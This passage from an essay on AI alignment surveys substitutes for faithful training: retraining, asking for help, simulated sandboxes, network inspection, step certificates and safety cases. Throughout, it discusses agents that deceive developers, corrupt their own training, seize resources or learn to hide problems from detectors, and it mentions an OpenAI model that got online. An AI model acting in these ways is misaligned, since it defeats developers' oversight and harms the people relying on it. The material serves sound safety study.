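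The proposal does not relax the loss condition, because the developer still needs a good objective to retrain on. One reader who later returned to the post thought existing techniques had mostly solved the low-stakes problem. The evidence from deployed systems is less clear. Waymo updates its cars' software continually, but its cars still passed some stopped school buses after the update meant to prevent this.

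The firm can partly control the stakes by limiting the agent to payments of $100 or holding each larger payment for a day. But the low-stakes assumption fails if agents can corrupt their own training or seize resources before anyone retrains them. Christiano also warns that even if no single decision is dangerous, people who can't understand what the agents are doing could lose control through thousands of small changes that each look harmless.

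### Asking for help

Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on a worktop that held only mugs and ingredients, and now finds a vase there. Its training doesn't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Plaut concludes from such cases in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that however well an agent generalises, it cannot always resolve the ambiguity. Developers also can't train an agent on every situation or have people watch every agent all the time. He proposes instead that the agent recognise when it is in an unfamiliar situation, ask a person for help, and do something safe until help arrives.

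Having the agent ask a person for help when the situation has changed replaces correspondence with two assumptions, that the agent notices the change and that the person knows the right answer. Imagine that a thousand firms use the office agent and that 1% of them, or ten firms, present it with something unfamiliar each day. If the agent notices 90% of these cases and raises a false alarm at 2% of the other firms, people receive about 29 requests a day, which a small team could handle. The agent would then act alone in one unfamiliar case a day instead of ten.

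The experiments fell far short of 90%. Plaut and his collaborators used the version of CoinRun in which the coin has moved and the agent still runs to the right-hand wall. At each step the agent could carry on or hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level. The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked for help when it had no strongly preferred action, and in the other, it asked at random with a fixed probability at every step. More sophisticated detectors, including one based on disagreement among several models, did no better than asking at the start of randomly chosen levels. Plaut describes all the results as moderate success at best.

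Asking at random at each step works because an agent that has missed the coin keeps playing, so it has more chances to ask. It also depends on the wrong goal being harmless, and here the agent only wastes time at the wall. Disagreement among models had helped Kenton and colleagues predict catastrophes in CoinRun, but it failed here, probably because every model had learned to move right and so they agreed.

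Plaut accepts the objection that a misaligned agent wouldn't ask. He says his method is meant for training, not for catching misaligned agents after release. He wants to build agents that are uncertain about their own objective, so that asking is the best way for them to find out what it is.

### Testing the design

A simulator can be useful without closely resembling the world if the developer doesn't intend to release what was trained in it. Jiang (2025), in *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, recalls a misunderstanding with a collaborator about simulating a wireless network. The collaborator thought they needed a faithful copy of the network, down to how radio waves reflect, so that a policy trained in the copy would work on the real equipment. Jiang only wanted a crude simulator to check whether the training procedure worked at all.

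Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* applies this idea to alignment. Developers would raise agents from scratch in simulated worlds, which Cannell calls simboxes, and score how altruistic they become. This would test the agents' architecture, meaning the basic design of their minds and how they learn, more than any individual agent. The worlds would be low-tech, with magic in place of technology, so that the agents lack even the concept of a computer simulation. In the most ambitious test, an agent that has conquered its world must choose between giving up its life to revive everyone else and ruling forever without them.

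Cannell tries to remove anything that would make agents behave well for the wrong reason. Agents who believed in a god who judges the dead might do good only to pass his judgement, so the designers have to invent religions without divine judgement.

The proposal drops the requirement that simulated worlds match the real one exactly, and assumes that a design which produces altruistic agents in many invented worlds will also do so in the real one. Defenders argue that human genes have changed little in 2,000 years, and that people seem about as capable of love now as they were then, despite living in a very different world. They also argue that the simulated worlds shouldn't match reality, because a wider range of worlds is more likely to cover the future.

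Critics reply that the same design could reliably produce good agents in the sandbox and bad ones in the real world, where the agent would learn from different experiences and deal with real people. They would be much more confident if a theory explained why the design should work and the simulations only had to confirm it. Gathering enough evidence is also hard, because each test of a design requires a whole new training run. After 30 runs in independently chosen worlds without a bad agent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about 10%, and it applies only to worlds of the kind tested.

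Cannell's plan also fits poorly with how companies build agents now. Today's models learn from large amounts of human text, which covers computers, simulations and AI testing. An agent raised in a simulated fantasy world would lack that knowledge, but it would also know nothing about office tasks such as processing invoices. Teaching it those tasks would expose it to the kind of new experience that worries the critics.

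### Evidence from inside the agent

Developers could also make up for a lack of correspondence by inspecting the trained network. They would work out how it functions, look for signs that it could cause a disaster and might try to, and refuse to release it if they found them. With this filter for dangerous agents, they wouldn't need to simulate the situations a chief executive faces, wait for the agent to do harm, or know beforehand how to build a safe one.

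Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a mathematical reason for looking inside. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that two networks can do equally well on the training set but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently elsewhere. They add that training can even favour the worse solution. Suppose solution *u* is simple but misaligned and solution *v* is complex but aligned. In Bayesian inference from *n* examples, the logarithm of the odds of *u* over *v* is approximately

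*n*(ℓ_v − ℓ_u) + (λ_v − λ_u) ln *n*,

where ℓ is a solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. If the misaligned solution has a loss 0.001 higher but a complexity 10 lower, the odds favour it until *n* reaches about 117,000. Beyond that, the aligned solution's accuracy counts for more. So a slightly wrong agent may win even when the data would eventually favour the right one. The formula describes an idealised form of learning, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training doesn't always find the solutions it predicts.

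The filter works only if people can understand a network well enough to notice anything dangerous. Sceptics doubt that this is affordable. Hardly anyone could explain how a laptop loads a web page down to the level of logic gates, although people designed laptops to be understandable and have written many textbooks about them. Around 2020, researchers had spent years studying one image-recognition network and still had only a rough account of how it worked. Even if the work grows only in proportion to the network's size, a fully understood agent might cost a hundred times as much as an opaque one. Supporters answer that only the developers need to understand the network, and that training might produce networks that are easier to understand, with little loss of performance.

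Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of this work, because researchers can check many of the results by experiment. He also describes an easier way to make an agent transparent, which is to build it from several models that communicate in readable text. This helps only if the text reflects what drives the agent's decisions, and Carlsmith expects such agents to be slower or more expensive than agents whose models share a memory people can't read.

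### A certificate for part of the world

A developer might settle for a guarantee that covers only some of what the agent does. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, begin by proving that a universal guarantee is impossible for an imperfect agent that chooses its actions from the current state alone. Whatever shortfall from the best possible performance the developer allows, the agent will exceed it on some sufficiently long series of goals.

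The method then certifies the probabilities of single steps, such as the chance that a supplier answers when the agent sends a query. The agent in effect bets on whether the step will succeed exactly *r* times in *n* attempts or exactly *r* + 1 times. The value of *r* at which its preference switches gives an estimate of the probability it is acting on. If the true probability is 0.9 and *n* is 50, a perfect agent switches at *r* = 45, and the estimate is 45.5/51, or about 0.89.

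Real agents bet less than perfectly. If an agent's chance of reaching each of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the estimate is at most

1 / [2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δ*P*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2δ),

where *P* is the true probability. With δ = 0.05 in the same example, that is about 0.016. The developer can therefore be confident that the agent understands this step, whatever it gets wrong elsewhere, and can let it make plans that use only certified steps.

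The certificate covers what the agent knows but not what it wants, so an agent that predicts suppliers' replies perfectly may still intend to cheat them. The procedure also needs the true probability as an input, so somebody must already have measured it. Lu and colleagues assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other. This excludes irreversible harm, so the result can't certify that an agent will avoid a catastrophe. It is still useful for checking competence at the critical steps of a long task.

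### What companies do in practice

AI companies combine several of these ideas in a safety case, without a proof for any of them. Each company must write down why it believes a model is safe enough and what that belief depends on. When an OpenAI model got online in September, the company had already written down the assumption that failed, so it knew what to repair before training could resume. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

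In 2025, Sam Bowman of Anthropic proposed an approach he called "bumpers", after the rails that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would set up many largely independent ways to detect misalignment in a model. When one of them picked up signs of it, they would go back to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again.

How well the approach works depends on how developers use the alarms. Carlsmith distinguishes between training a model against a detector and using the detector only to check the result. Suppose half of all training runs produce a good model, 45% produce a bad one that the detector catches, and 5% produce a bad one that it misses. If the developers discard every model that fails and start over, about 9% of the models that pass will be bad. If they instead train the failures until the alarm stops, and half of those learn only to hide the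 problem, the figure rises to 27.5%. Starting over many times also selects for models that the detector misses, but Carlsmith expects this to happen much more slowly.

### Which substitutes work together

Substitutes add the most protection when they fail for different reasons. Two recurring causes of failure are an agent that deceives its developers and people who misjudge what they see.

| Substitute | If the agent is deceptive | Where it relies on human judgement |
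|---|---|---|
| Predicting how agents generalise | Fails unless developers can first rule out deception | Deciding whether the agent followed instructions |
| Continual retraining | Still works if no few decisions can do much harm | Supplying the objective |
| Asking for help | Fails, because the agent won't ask | Giving the right answer |
| Simulated worlds | Works if the agents don't suspect a test | Scoring altruism |
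| Inspecting the network | Works if the inspection misses nothing important | Recognising a dangerous mechanism |
| Certifying single steps | Says nothing about intentions | Measuring the true probabilities |

Asking for help combines well with certificates, because an agent could ask whenever its plan uses an uncertified step. Both methods still need protection against deception, which inspection might provide. Retraining combines well with limits on what the agent can do, because the limits keep the stakes low. Adding a second behavioural test helps little against an agent that recognises both tests.

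Every row of the table relies on human judgement somewhere, so the capability condition is the hardest to replace. Debate and other kinds of AI assistance may extend people's judgement, but experiments so far have shown this only on questions that somebody could already answer.

For the office agent, the most useful substitutes are probably routine controls. Limiting each payment to $100 and having a person phone every supplier who changes bank details would protect the firm from theft more than another million days in the same simulator would. However, both rules take time and become harder to keep as the firm hands more of its business to the agent.
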